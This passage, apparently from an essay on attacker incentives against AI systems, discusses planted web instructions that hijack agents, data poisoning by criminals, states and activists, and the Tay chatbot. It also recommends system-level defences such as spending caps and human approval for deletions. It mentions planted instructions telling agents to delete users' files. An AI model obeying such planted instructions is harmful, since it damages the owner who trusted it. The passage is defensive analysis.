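Some of the defences that Raff and colleagues recommend don't work against planted instructions. For example, they suggest asking users for a credit card or another form of identification, so that an attacker can't query the model anonymously. But a thief who plants instructions on a web page doesn't need to log in to the victim's agent, because the agent visits the page with its owner's permission.

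Their main recommendation, to change the system around the model instead of making the model robust, is more useful for agents than for picture classifiers. Making a classifier robust causes more mistakes on ordinary pictures, but a $10 spending cap doesn't make an agent worse at finding software, though its owner will have to approve a $15 purchase. So successful attacks on agents do more harm to the victim, but agents also allow defences with few drawbacks that aren't available for a spam filter.

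### Attackers who don't need a profit

Some attackers want something other than money, so profit is the wrong test of whether they will attack. A government that pays for propaganda doesn't need to turn an attack into money and can wait a year for a new model. Raff and colleagues advise governments to take attacks on models more seriously than most companies do, because hostile states have the resources to try many methods at once.

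These attackers also have alternatives to poisoning a model. A propagandist can buy advertisements or pay people to post on social media, and a spy agency can bribe an employee. But success may be worth much more to them than to ordinary criminals. Each purchase was worth $200 after cash-out to the crew that poisoned the fraud filter, while learning one secret or changing one decision might be worth millions to a state.

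Rivals may also accept a loss on the attack itself. A developer that spends heavily on copying Claude can recover the money by selling its own model. In 2011, Google presented evidence that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was copying Google's search results. Microsoft disputed this. Raff and colleagues cite the case to show that a company can also use planted data defensively, to find out who is copying it.

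Activists and disgruntled workers may not want money from the attack either. For the artists who use Nightshade and the data labellers who feared for their jobs, the goal was to damage the model.

Vandals need even less. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist posts. Tay learned from its conversations as they happened, so users saw results almost immediately. Many of the planted instructions that Google found on the web were also jokes or experiments, including several that told agents to delete their users' files.

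A more capable agent makes an attack done as a joke more dangerous but no more profitable. If an agent can delete a company's customer records, a bored teenager could cause more damage than a professional thief would have reason to. To protect against this, the company needs backups and a rule that the agent can't delete anything important without a person's approval, since spending limits and refunds don't help.
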